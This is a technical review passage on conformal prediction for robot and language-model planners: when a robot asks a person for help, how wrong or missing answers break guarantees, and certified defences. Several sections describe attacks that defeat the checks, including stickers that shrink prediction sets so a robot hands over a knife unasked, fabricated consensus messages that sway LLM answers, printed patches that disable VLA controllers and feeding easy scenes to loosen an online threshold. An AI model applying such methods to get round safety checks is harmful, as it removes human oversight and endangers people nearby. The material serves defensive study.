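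The teammates used the same object list and language model as the first robot, so they had no additional information, and changing the order did little more than reword the prompt. Keeping an order because it produced single-action sets also carries a statistical risk, since a set can shrink to one action when the correct one drops out. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order also varies in the calibration data. However, coverage over randomly chosen orders need not hold for orders that the robots select by their results.

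### Training a model to need less help

The language models in these planners were not trained with prediction sets in mind. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, add a term for set size to the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. For one training example, the loss is

L = −log p_y + λ · 1(p_y ≥ δ) · max(p_max − δ, 0),

where p_y is the probability of the correct action, p_max is the highest probability of any wrong action, δ is the cut-off for entering the set and λ is the weight of the new term. The function 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise, though training uses a smooth version of it. While the correct action is outside the set, only the first term matters, so the model learns to get the answer right. Once the correct action is in the set, the second term pushes the strongest wrong action out. The software recalculates δ from calibration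 data as the model changes.

The tests used Gemma3-1B, a small language model, in a simulated grid world where a robot finds and moves keys, balls and boxes. The simulator gives the model a correct list of objects and their positions. Without fine-tuning, the robot needed help at every step. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the first term of the loss, with CoFineLLM.

| Target | Help rate, ordinary | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
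|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary fine-tuning. The extra term helped most at loose targets and very little at the 96% target, which is closer to what a safety application would need.

The researchers then ran 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating. The help rate was 11.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6% with CoFineLLM, and CoFineLLM's plans covered 98.1% of missions against a target of 95%. Both help rates were lower than in the familiar scenes, which suggests the new missions were easier. The object list was still correct, so the test did not measure the effect of perception errors.

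### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

A person's answer is no use if the robot cannot do what they choose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish an unclear instruction from a movement that the robot has not mastered. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), runs several times during a task:

1. The robot's learned controller proposes ten possible movements. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, predicts the outcome of each.
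2. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The software merges duplicates and adds "none of the above".
3. Another vision-language model gives each description a probability, and conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set.
4. If the set contains a single movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction using the answer and repeats the check. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement. The recorded corrections train a small additional model.

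Because vision-language models tend to be overconfident, UPS has the model list the possible meanings of the instruction before it chooses. Suppose the user says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that chooses directly is likely to pick that hole. If it first gives a probability of 0.15 to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 0.15, because no movement fits that meaning. Yuan and colleagues found that this method asked fewer unnecessary questions than step-by-step reasoning, which led to questions in almost every case.

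The UPS experiments used a physical arm to put a cup into one of two bins and a table leg into one of two holes. They used 80 scenarios for calibration, half of them ambiguous, and 40 for testing, with a target of 85%. In the cup task, an uncalibrated version of the checking step raised success by 45 points for clear instructions but only 15 points for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions, but that is three more successes in 20 trials, too few to measure the benefit precisely.

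Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which a person physically helped the robot. In the cup task this was 6% with UPS, 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% for a robot that asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. In the table-leg task the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. The measure favours UPS because it counts a spoken question as one step, however long it took to answer. It also favours the method where a person steps in at will, because it ignores the effort of watching the robot constantly.

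UPS starts from camera images, so it doesn't need an object list. But the model that chooses between outcomes works from written descriptions, and the guarantee assumes those descriptions are accurate. If the knife is described as a spatula, the set may again contain only one option.

### The trade between reliability and interventions

Engineers still have to decide what a robot should do about the options it cannot rule out. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that robot manipulation lacks a principled account of which signals should trigger which kind of help.

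In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm emptying a drawer and sorting objects on a cluttered table while they changed the lighting, textures, clutter and camera quality. Their software estimates the probability that the robot will fail if its learned model keeps control. The robot continues if the estimate is below 0.2, and pauses to look again if it is between 0.2 and 0.5. A conventional motion planner takes over at 0.5 or above.

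The trials compared the calibrated version with two alternatives. One had no supervision, and the other used a cut-off on the raw uncertainty score, tuned to intervene about as often as the calibrated version in ordinary conditions. In ordinary conditions, all versions completed every task. The table gives averages for the changed conditions.

| Supervision | Task completed | Episodes with a collision | Interventions per episode |
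|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 71.7% | 0 |
| Calibrated | 77.2% | 66.9% | 11.5 |
| Uncalibrated cut-off | 89.5% | 43.4% | 21.6 |

The robot was safest with the uncalibrated cut-off because it intervened almost twice as often. Over 100 episodes, it made about 1,010 more interventions than the calibrated version, completed 12 more tasks, and had collisions in 23 or 24 fewer episodes. No person was involved, so the interventions mainly added time. Calling an operator for each one would have been much more burdensome.

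The calibrated version let the learned model continue, after a pause, until its estimated risk of failure reached 50%. A lower limit would have produced more interventions, so the result does not show that calibration makes a robot less safe. Calibration brings the estimated risk closer to the actual rate of failure, but it does not determine how much risk to accept.

Another approach is to choose the cut-off from the results of whole tasks. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a small network to predict how far the robot's next action will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a cut-off. They run calibration tasks with each candidate cut-off and count the failures. A cut-off passes if so few failures would be unlikely when the true failure rate is at the acceptable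 maximum. They choose the passing cut-off with the fewest requests for help. With 100 runs, 20 candidates, a 20% limit on failures and 90% confidence overall, a cut-off could have at most nine failures and still pass.

This procedure handles closed-loop shift directly, because each calibration run already includes the effects of asking at that cut-off, but it needs many more runs. In simulated manipulation tasks with three robot models, average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 points, and the robot asked at 20.8% to 49.0% of steps. For the model that asked most, success was 62.8% without help, 65.5% when the robot asked just as often but at random steps, and 72.0% with the calibrated rule. Most of the gain for that model therefore came from asking at the right time.

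### If the person answers wrongly

KnowNo, S-ATLAS and CoFineLLM assume that the person chooses correctly from the set or stops the robot if the correct action is missing. In KnowNo's sorting trial, the researchers simulated the person's preferences, so the results do not include mistakes that a real user might make.

Even if a person has only a 2% chance of answering each question wrongly, and the errors are independent, they will make at least one mistake in about 18% of missions with ten questions. That alone is more than the 15% failure rate the kitchen trial allowed.

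A stricter calibration target can increase failures if people sometimes answer wrongly. CoFineLLM's help rate rose from 9.7% to 13.3% when the target increased from 95% to 96%. Over a 20-step mission, that averages 0.72 extra questions. If 2% of answers are wrong, the extra questions add about 1.4 percentage points to the failure rate, more than the one point by which the stricter target lowers the allowed failure rate.

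A wrong answer can also undermine later steps by leading to situations that never occurred in calibration. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility in the proof for S-ATLAS. They also make the unusual requirement that, when several actions are correct, the person must choose the one with the highest model confidence. The robot therefore has to show the person its scores, and choosing a different correct action can take the plan outside the guarantee.

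The calibration by Liu and colleagues does not require a perfect helper, because it counts a run that fails through a bad answer as a failure. The calibration holds only if the helper in use is like the one it was done with. In their tests, the "expert" was another trained model that answered immediately. On the longest tasks, the robot with the highest help rate asked for help at 66.3% of steps but completed only 42.7% of tasks, so having a helper available does not ensure success.

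### If nobody answers

The proofs that rely on a faithful helper also assume that an answer arrives. If none does, the software needs another rule, such as carrying out the most likely option. The robot would then perform like the one without help, whose plans were correct in 62% of kitchen trials, compared with 87% with help. An engineer who adds such a rule should calibrate with it in place and account for the share of questions that go unanswered.

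Waiting is usually better if the robot can wait safely. In *SentryVLA* (2026), software pauses an arm when a score for unusual internal states passes a threshold. In all 20 runs without this monitor, the arm continued until its built-in safety system triggered a protective stop. With the monitor, this happened in four of 20 runs, and in the other 16 the arm halted earlier and could wait for help. Because every unmonitored run failed, the test doesn't show how often the monitor would pause a robot that was doing well.

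Pausing is not always safe, either. In the simulations by Ghaleb and colleagues, some contacts happened while the arm was pausing or while the fallback planner was controlling it. A robot standing in a doorway during an evacuation may need to finish a movement before it asks a person.

Someone who looks after several robots may take minutes to reply, and by then a child may have moved or another person may have picked up the bowl. The robot would need to look again and recalculate the set before acting, and the set might no longer include the option the person chose.

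### What the person can see

Whether a question can expose a perception error depends on what the person sees. S-ATLAS gives the person the set of actions along with the language model's prompt, which includes the object list. If a knife is listed as a "spatula", someone who reads only this text cannot tell. KnowNo also asks in words. A person in the kitchen could look at the counter and stop the robot, but a person elsewhere would need at least a camera image.

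An image is better than text because a person may recognise a knife that the detector misnamed. But if glare hides the blade or a box blocks the camera's view, a remote helper cannot see it either, while someone in the room can look from another angle. The expert model in the tests by Liu and colleagues also acted on the current observation, so bad images could have misled both it and the robot. None of these trials compared helpers in the room with helpers at a screen.

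Ren and colleagues state that their set-up does not consider a person who corrects the robot's observations. The robot also doesn't ask when the instruction is clear but the label is wrong, so even a person who could spot the error gets no chance to correct it. The robot could address uncertainty about the label by showing the person a picture of the object and asking them to choose from a set of labels, such as {spatula, knife}. Sundarsingh's planner had such sets, but its robot moved to get a better view instead of asking.

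## Attack experiments on calibrated confidence

A helper can correct a robot only if the robot asks, and an attacker can keep it from asking. In the kitchen example, the knife's confidence of 0.30 is just above the cut-off of 0.26, so the prediction set is {spatula, knife} and the checker blocks the handover. Suppose an attacker puts a pattern on the knife's handle that changes the scores to 0.97 for spatula and 0.02 for knife. The prediction set is now {spatula}, so the knife rule does not apply. The robot acts on every single-label set and cannot tell whether the label is correct, so it hands over the knife without asking.

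### An input chosen after calibration

The coverage guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Once the engineer has fixed the threshold, an attacker violates this assumption by searching for an image in which the true label has a high nonconformity score. The knife's score in the altered image is 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.74, and it will probably exceed the threshold each time the attacker uses the same pattern. The calibration data and the arithmetic are still correct, but the guarantee does not apply to the altered image.

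A stricter target gives little protection. With 19 cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.95, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.05, which still leaves out the knife at 0.02. At 99%, 19 cases are too few for a finite threshold, so every set contains every label, and the attack fails but the robot can't hand over anything.

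Average coverage can hide the attack. If an attacker alters one encounter in 20 and always succeeds, but the sets still cover at least 90% of the unaltered encounters, coverage over all encounters is at least 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9). An engineer monitoring that figure would see a small dip, although the sets failed in every encounter the attacker altered.

The attacker doesn't have to change the classifier's top label. If the pattern only lowers the knife's score from 0.30 to 0.25 and raises the spatula's from 0.66 to 0.71, the top label is still "spatula" and accuracy is the same, but the knife has dropped out of the prediction set. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv described attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its accuracy. A robustness test that only counts wrong labels would miss these attacks.

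### Prediction sets that shrink to a wrong answer

The most detailed measurements of this failure come from language models answering text questions. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, gave multiple-choice questions to four openly available models and calibrated their prediction sets for 90% coverage while each model answered alone. They then repeated the questions after showing each model six fabricated messages from other "models" that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 73.9%, or to about 86% with a 95% target. When the fabricated messages disagreed with one another, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

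The question stayed the same, but the messages moved probability from the correct answer to the wrong one, and the correct answer fell below the cut-off. In one run, the correct answer dropped out of the sets for 19.8% of questions and entered them for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

Average coverage understates the damage an attacker can do by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make one system. Under attack, its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. For the tenth of questions where the correct answer had been just above the cut-off, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. An attacker needs the correct answers to find exactly those questions, but attackers without them did almost as much damage (see table). Each attacked one question in ten.

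| How the attacker chose the questions | Loss of coverage on those questions |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 points |
| Largest prediction sets | 37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence of an unrelated model | 36.4 points |
| At random | 14.3 points |

The first attacker reduced coverage on the chosen questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. The third attacker had never used the system before the attack.

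Hu and Su also tested a rule like KnowNo's for when to ask a person. In 12.1% of the questions where the messages changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the prediction set shrank to the wrong answer alone, so the system acted on it without asking. With single models in place of the combined one, the share was 0.2% for Gemma-9B, 28.7% for Qwen-7B and 71.4% for Qwen-32B, the largest model they tested.

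Confidence in ordinary conditions did not predict these differences. Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B had almost the same average confidence in the correct answer when they answered alone (0.743 and 0.753), but the false messages reduced it by 0.15 for Gemma-9B and by 0.75 for Qwen-7B. Qwen-32B was the most confident model before the attack. How often a model switched its answer in a trial attack predicted its loss of coverage much better than its confidence did, so engineers have to run trial attacks to compare models.

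The obvious repairs did not help much. Conformal prediction can correct for a changed mix of inputs by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Here the questions are the same before and after the attack, so all the weights are equal and the correction does nothing. If the engineer counts the messages as part of the input, the attacker can write different messages once the weights are fixed. Calibrating each model separately left three of the four with coverage between 61% and 74%, below the 90% target.

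Calibrating on questions that came with false messages restored coverage to 90% by lowering the cut-off from 0.103 to 0.009. The system then acted on its own on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and used without false messages. This method also requires the engineer to know in advance which questions will come with false messages, and anyone who knew that could delete the messages instead.

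These tests did not involve robots, but the scoring method is close to KnowNo's, which also compares the probabilities of lettered options. S-ATLAS, the planner for teams of robots, includes teammates' earlier choices in its calibration, but those teammates are honest. A compromised teammate that sent false choices would probably create the same mismatch. Hu and Su leave a full attack on a working multi-agent system to future work.

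### Prediction sets that grow until the robot stops

The false messages had the opposite effect on most questions. They reduced the share of questions on which the combined system acted alone from 44.6% to 9.2%, so a person would have had to answer far more often. An attacker may want this, because a robot that treats everything as dangerous does no work.

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured how large the sets can become on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The attacker knew the network completely but could change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, usually too little for a person to notice. With ordinary networks, the sets contained an average of 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100 without an attack, and nearly every class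 under attack.

Coverage stayed on target in this test because Liu and colleagues attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images, which kept the two groups exchangeable. The attack pushed the true labels' scores so high in both groups that the threshold included almost every label. Liu and colleagues list this set-up as a limitation because it assumes that the engineer knows the attack in advance. A threshold from clean images would have produced smaller prediction sets, but they would often have missed the true label.

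Nobody has tested how larger prediction sets would affect a robot, but earlier trials allow an estimate. The site in Sundarsingh's tests was 25 m wide. If an attacker added "person" to the sets of three trees in a row, each tree would close off a strip 10 m wide instead of 3 m, and together they could block the site's full width. The robot would look for better views and, if the effect held from every side, would never reach its goal.

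The extra questions can also cause unsafe actions, because each one is another chance for a wrong answer, and people who get many pointless questions may well answer less carefully.

A set-enlarging attack can also produce an empty set. In the kitchen, the set can never hold four labels, because each needs a confidence of at least 0.26 and four of those would add up to more than one. If the attacker spreads the confidence evenly over four labels, each gets 0.25 and the set is empty. A checker that stops when the set is empty stays safe, but one that treats an empty set as a sign of no known hazard, as CoSMO does, becomes less cautious.

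### Training on attacked images

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, alone or alongside clean ones. Liu and colleagues found that it made the prediction sets usable again. Under a strong attack, the sets averaged 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10, 14.29 on CIFAR-100 and 17.75 on a collection of 200 bird species. On CIFAR-10, the network's top label was right for only 47.75% of attacked images, but the sets contained the true label for 93.25%. A robot that has to tell apart ten kinds of object may be able to plan around two or three candidates, but a set of 14 out of 100 would often include something dangerous.

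Training that improves accuracy under attack can also make the prediction sets larger. On CIFAR-100, a more advanced training method called MART raised accuracy on attacked images from 24.89% to 27.41%, but the average set grew from 14.29 to 15.26 labels. Accuracy on clean images fell from 68.92% to 59.66%, which would affect a robot even when no one was attacking it. Liu and colleagues designed training methods that aim for small sets, and the best of them reduced the average on CIFAR-100 to 11.61 labels, with some loss of accuracy. Against a different attack, which makes the network as uncertain as possible, the same method reduced the average by only about one label, from 23.82 to 22.85.

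Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, went further by building an attack that maximises the size of the prediction set. They also trained networks to resist it. The attacker knows the network and the true label but not the engineer's coverage target. The table gives the average number of labels in the set for four training methods. PGD training is the basic form of adversarial training, and TRADES and MART are later refinements.

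| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 4.15 | 4.50 | 32.93 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 | 8.81 | 32.30 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 | 8.65 | 35.38 |
| Bao and colleagues' method | 1.24 | 3.11 | 8.41 | 32.07 |

All these networks had been trained on attacked images, but the sets of the last three still grew two- to fourfold. The PGD-trained network's sets barely changed, because it was already uncertain about clean images. The new training method had a clear advantage with ten classes and almost none with 100. The new attack was only slightly stronger than an ordinary one that aims to cause wrong labels. For MART on CIFAR-10, the new attack produced sets of 5.40 labels and the ordinary one produced sets of 5.19. A robot's designer should therefore expect ordinary attacks to enlarge the sets too.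 As in the 2024 tests, Bao and colleagues also attacked the calibration images, and coverage stayed near 90%.

The prediction sets are only as useful as the confidence scores behind them, and adversarial training does not reliably improve those scores. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) studied classifiers that reject a prediction when their uncertainty is above a cut-off, without using conformal prediction. A newer training method, IKL-AT, had higher average accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images than the basic method, 69.90% against 68.05%. But it was slightly worse on a measure of how many wrong predictions the classifier accepts (8.00 against 7.85, where lower is better), so the gain in accuracy did not make it better at recognising errors.

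Under attack, the networks were often confident in their wrong predictions. If at most 5% of the accepted predictions could be wrong, three of the strongest existing methods could accept only 18%, 23% and 26% of attacked images. A robot held to that standard would have to stop or ask about at least 74% of them. Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that also penalises changes in the network's uncertainty under attack. It raised average accuracy to 71.84% and lowered the error measure to 6.52, so both can improve together. These tests used small photographs with limited pixel changes, and Sournac and colleagues list object detection as future work.

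### Calibrating for an attack of the wrong strength

The tests by Liu and by Bao assumed that the engineer knows the attack exactly. Qian and Xing (2025) relaxed this assumption in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. They calibrated on images attacked at a strength of 8 or 16 colour steps and tested on images attacked at strengths from 2 to 14 or from 10 to 22, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell as the test attack grew stronger, and at any given test strength, a stronger calibration attack gave higher coverage.

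Qian and Xing treat coverage between 88% and 92% as acceptable and ask how wide a range of test attack strengths keeps it there. Under their theorem, which assumes small attacks and smooth scores, the width of that range is proportional to the coverage tolerance. It is inversely proportional to how steeply the confidence changes with the image and to how many calibration scores lie close to the threshold. When either is large, the calibration attack must match the test attack closely to keep coverage acceptable. According to the theorem, a stronger calibration attack moves the range towards stronger test attacks without widening it. In the experiments the range did widen, so the formula is at best a rough guide for attacks of this size.

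An engineer who uses this approach has to guess how strong the attacker is. If the guess is too low, coverage falls below the target. If it is too high, or nobody attacks, the sets cover more than they need to and the robot is over-cautious in everyday operation. Qian and Xing found that adversarial training made the sets substantially smaller, which reduces this over-caution. They calibrated and tested with a simple single-step attack, while Liu and colleagues used 100 steps. A more effective attack at the same nominal strength would do more damage than the calibration allowed for.

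All these limits concern small changes to every pixel. A printed sticker covers only part of the image but can change that part as much as the printer allows, so calibrating for changes of 8 steps does not prepare a system for this attack.

### Printed patterns that disable robots

Stickers of this kind, called adversarial patches, have proved effective against vision-language-action models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker one publicly available model, OpenVLA-7B, and no information about the model controlling the robot. The attacker had to make a single pattern that worked across tasks. The researchers placed it in the scene where it covered none of the objects.

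In LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the target model completed 98.25% of tasks without the patch and 5.75% with it. With patches made using six earlier objectives, it completed between 41.25% and 69.25%. A second patch, which Lu and colleagues made using a model trained on recordings of real robots, reduced its success rate to 40.25%. Four other target models, each trained on one group of tasks, were harder to disrupt. Their average success rate fell from 97.00% to 43.50% with the first patch and to 61.50% with the second.

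The attack carries over to other models because they represent images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues compared the internal features of their attack model with those of a target and found that a linear formula explained about 65% of the variation. This similarity is not very surprising, since the targets in the main tests are descended from OpenVLA-7B. Lu and colleagues report that their method still strengthened the attack in a harder test on π0, which has a different design and different training data.

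These results show that an attacker can disable a robot's controller without access to it, but not that an attacker can make the robot do a particular harmful thing. The researchers designed the patch to disrupt the task in any way possible and measured only task success, which counts an arm that misses the bowl and an arm that hits a person as the same failure. The tests also included no safety checker or prediction sets.

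### Deceiving the map and the labeller together

No published experiment appears to have altered a real or simulated scene to deceive a robot whose safety checker uses prediction sets, and then measured what the robot did. The case against such checkers therefore relies on results from image classifiers, language models and robots without checkers, and applying any of those results to a kitchen robot requires inference.

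An attack might also mislead robots that keep correcting their sets during use. CoSMO, for example, updates its threshold with labels from a stronger model on a remote server. If both models receive the same camera image, one pattern on the knife might lead both to answer "spatula". This is plausible because patches transfer between related robot controllers, but Lu and colleagues did not attack object detectors or labelling models. If it happened, the sets would narrow each time the robot looked at the knife, as they do when both models make the same accidental mistake.

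The threshold also applies to other objects, so the damage could spread to them. With a target error rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, 80 false successes in a row raise the working error rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The prediction sets for everything else the robot sees are then much narrower than the engineer intended.

Without deceiving the labeller, an attacker could exploit the update rule by showing the robot only easy scenes, which narrow the sets, and then a difficult one. After 160 easy steps, the sets could miss 20 times in a row before the rule widened them to include everything. The long-run guarantee permits this, so the attacker can choose when the errors happen.

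Separate sources of evidence would make both attacks harder. The labelling model could use a picture from another camera, or a person in the room could label a random sample of objects, including some with single-label sets. A person would probably recognise a knife with a strange sticker on it. Random checks would find a pattern that an attacker uses for weeks, but would probably come too late for one used once.

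Looking again from another position is a weaker safeguard. It helps if the patch works only from certain angles, but Lu and colleagues randomly varied their patch's position, skew and rotation while making it, so that it would work wherever it appeared in the image. A robot that drives closer may also see more of the patch.

### Weak attacks and accidental errors

Prediction sets are still useful despite these attacks, since most perception errors are accidents and many attackers are weak. A checker that relies on the top label approves the kitchen handover even with no attacker involved, while a checker with calibrated sets blocks it even if a smudge or a weak attack lowers the knife's score to 0.27. When the camera has a clear view and the knife starts at 0.90, an attacker only has to push its score below the spatula's to change the top label, but must push it below 0.26 to remove the knife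 from the set. That extra distance helps against an attacker who can only try patterns and watch what happens, but it helps little against one with full knowledge of the network. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an attacker with that knowledge could make the true label's score almost useless.

The language-model tests support the same view. On the questions where false messages changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, acting on the top answer would have failed every time. The set-based rule acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of them. With Qwen-32B it did so in 71.4%, so the protection depends heavily on the model. Calibrated sets also worked fairly well when lighting and tree positions changed in Sundarsingh's trials.

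How much an attacker gains depends on what a small prediction set allows the robot to do. If the sets only add caution to a fixed minimum, such as staying 0.5 m from every object, an attack that shrinks them removes the extra caution but not the minimum. If a single-label set lets the robot come closer than that minimum, or skip a question it would otherwise have asked, the attack can make the robot less careful than one that can't perceive object types.

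## Certificates that hold against bounded attacks

Calibrating on attacked images protects a robot only if the engineer has guessed the attack correctly. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size, so the engineer has to choose only the size, ε. The guarantee then becomes

P(the set for x̃ contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ε,

where x is the image the camera would have recorded without an attacker and x̃ is the altered image. The distance ‖x̃ − x‖₂, known as the ℓ2 norm of the change, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

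Proving that a certificate holds against bounded attacks requires a limit on how far such an attack can raise the true label's nonconformity score. An ordinary network gives no useful limit, because a tiny change to the image can change its output a lot.

### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler, Weng and colleagues got round this problem in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2021) by averaging the score over random noise, a technique known as randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had already used it to certify a classifier's top label. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, describe the version for prediction sets:

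1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Run the network on each copy and average each label's nonconformity score.
3. Transform the average with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and a score of 0.84 becomes about 1.
4. Calibrate as usual on the transformed scores, then raise the threshold by ε/σ.

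Adding noise to two similar images produces largely the same collection of noisy images, so the average score cannot differ much between the two. The proof bounds the difference by considering every score function whose average is p when the noise is centred on the clean image x. When the noise is centred on x̃ instead, the highest average any of these functions can reach is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). On the transformed scale, an attack of size ε can therefore raise a score by at most ε/σ, whatever the network's design. If the true label was within the ordinary threshold before the attack, it is within the raised threshold afterwards, so coverage stays at 1 − α or above.

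Suppose the kitchen robot's threshold of 0.74 came from smoothed scores and the engineer wants protection against attacks of up to ε = 0.5σ. On the transformed scale, 0.74 becomes 0.64, and adding 0.5 gives 1.14, or a score of about 0.87. The set now includes labels with a confidence of about 0.13 or more, instead of 0.26 or more. The strongest permitted attack can lower the knife's confidence only from 0.30 to about 0.15, so the knife stays in the set and the checker blocks the handover. The spoon's confidence can rise from 0.04 to at most 0.11, so the spoon stays out. To remove the knife, an attacker would have to change the image by at least 0.62σ.

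The certified checker applies its stricter test to every image because it cannot detect which ones someone has altered, so it also blocks some safe actions on unaltered images. For example, if the object is a spatula and the classifier assigns 0.84 to "spatula" and 0.14 to "knife", an ordinary checker allows the handover and the certified one blocks it.

The correction depends only on the ratio ε/σ, so more noise reduces it. But the network then has to recognise objects in noisier images, so developers usually train it on noisy images. In tests reported in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), less noise gave smaller sets when ε was small, but those sets grew faster as ε increased.

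### The error in the average

The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but real software estimates that average from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler's method did not account for the estimation error, so its guarantee did not hold for the software people ran, although its coverage in tests was good. Bounding the error separately for every calibration case does not work well, because with 10,000 cases and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that all the bounds hold is about 0.0045%.

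Yan and colleagues instead treat the estimated average as the score itself. The software estimates it in the same way for calibration cases and new cases, so the two remain exchangeable and calibration needs no correction. The true average matters only for comparing the clean and attacked versions of the new image, so the estimation error enters twice. With N noisy copies, each allowance is

b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

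where β is the chance that the allowance is too small. Calibrating for 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α makes up for that chance.

With N = 256 and β = 0.001, the values that Yan and colleagues used, b is about 0.12. In the kitchen, the first allowance raises the threshold from 0.74 to 0.86, the attack raises it to 0.94, and the second allowance raises it to 1.06. The guarantee still holds, but no score can exceed 1, so every set contains every label and the robot treats every object as a possible knife.

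On real data, too, the corrected method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. In each case ε was half of σ, at 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues' main remedy is to transform each score before averaging, so that fewer scores lie close to the threshold and raising it admits fewer extra labels. The transformation doesn't require retraining, but it uses 500 additional labelled cases.

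With the transformation and 256 copies, the average set shrank to 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.06 on CIFAR-100, or 18.30 on CIFAR-100 after further training of the network. On ImageNet, shrinking the set also required a tighter statistical bound, and the smallest average was 59.12 labels. Adding copies shrinks the sets only gradually. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies took 16 times as much computation and reduced the average from 2.29 to 1.82 labels.

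### Verifiers in place of noise

A neural network verifier computes limits on a network's output for every input within a given distance of an image. It works through the network layer by layer, so it needs the weights but not noisy copies of the image. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses these limits in two ways. One version runs the verifier on each new image and includes a label if its lowest possible score is within the ordinary threshold. The other runs the verifier only during calibration, replaces each calibration score with its highest possible value, and applies the resulting threshold to new images without running the verifier again.

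The table gives their results under attack with a 90% target. The attacks used ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The smoothing method is the corrected version with the transformation, run with 1,024 copies.

| Method | CIFAR-10: coverage, labels per set | CIFAR-100: coverage, labels per set | TinyImageNet: coverage, labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 87.8%, 1.72 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 88.6%, 38.20 |
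| Smoothing | 98.3%, 8.36 | 92.5%, 26.38 | 93.1%, 90.64 |
| Verifier on each new image | 98.6%, 4.45 | 97.1%, 22.53 | 95.8%, 72.49 |
| Verifier during calibration | 99.5%, 5.02 | 98.3%, 23.68 | 96.5%, 77.76 |

These attacks barely lowered the coverage of the ordinary sets, which fell about two points short of the target on CIFAR-10. The certified sets made up the shortfall but were 2.6 times as large. A certificate has to cover the worst attack that the verifier cannot rule out, which may be much worse than any real attack, so coverage ends up far above 90%. The researchers may also have missed stronger attacks of the same size, but probably not ones strong enough to explain a gap this large.

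The comparison makes smoothing look worse than it needs to, because Jeary and colleagues did not train their networks on noisy images. Yan and colleagues used networks trained on noisy images and got smaller CIFAR-10 prediction sets at an ε four times as large.

Verifying each new image took about 0.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds with the larger CIFAR-100 network, while computing the smoothed scores took 0.09 seconds for either. For TinyImageNet, Jeary and colleagues switched to a faster, looser verifier, which took 0.2 seconds. Verifying during calibration instead avoids this delay, which would suit a robot, but the engineer has to recalibrate to change ε. All these networks were small or medium-sized. For large networks, they expect exact verification to be infeasible and faster methods to give limits too loose to be useful.

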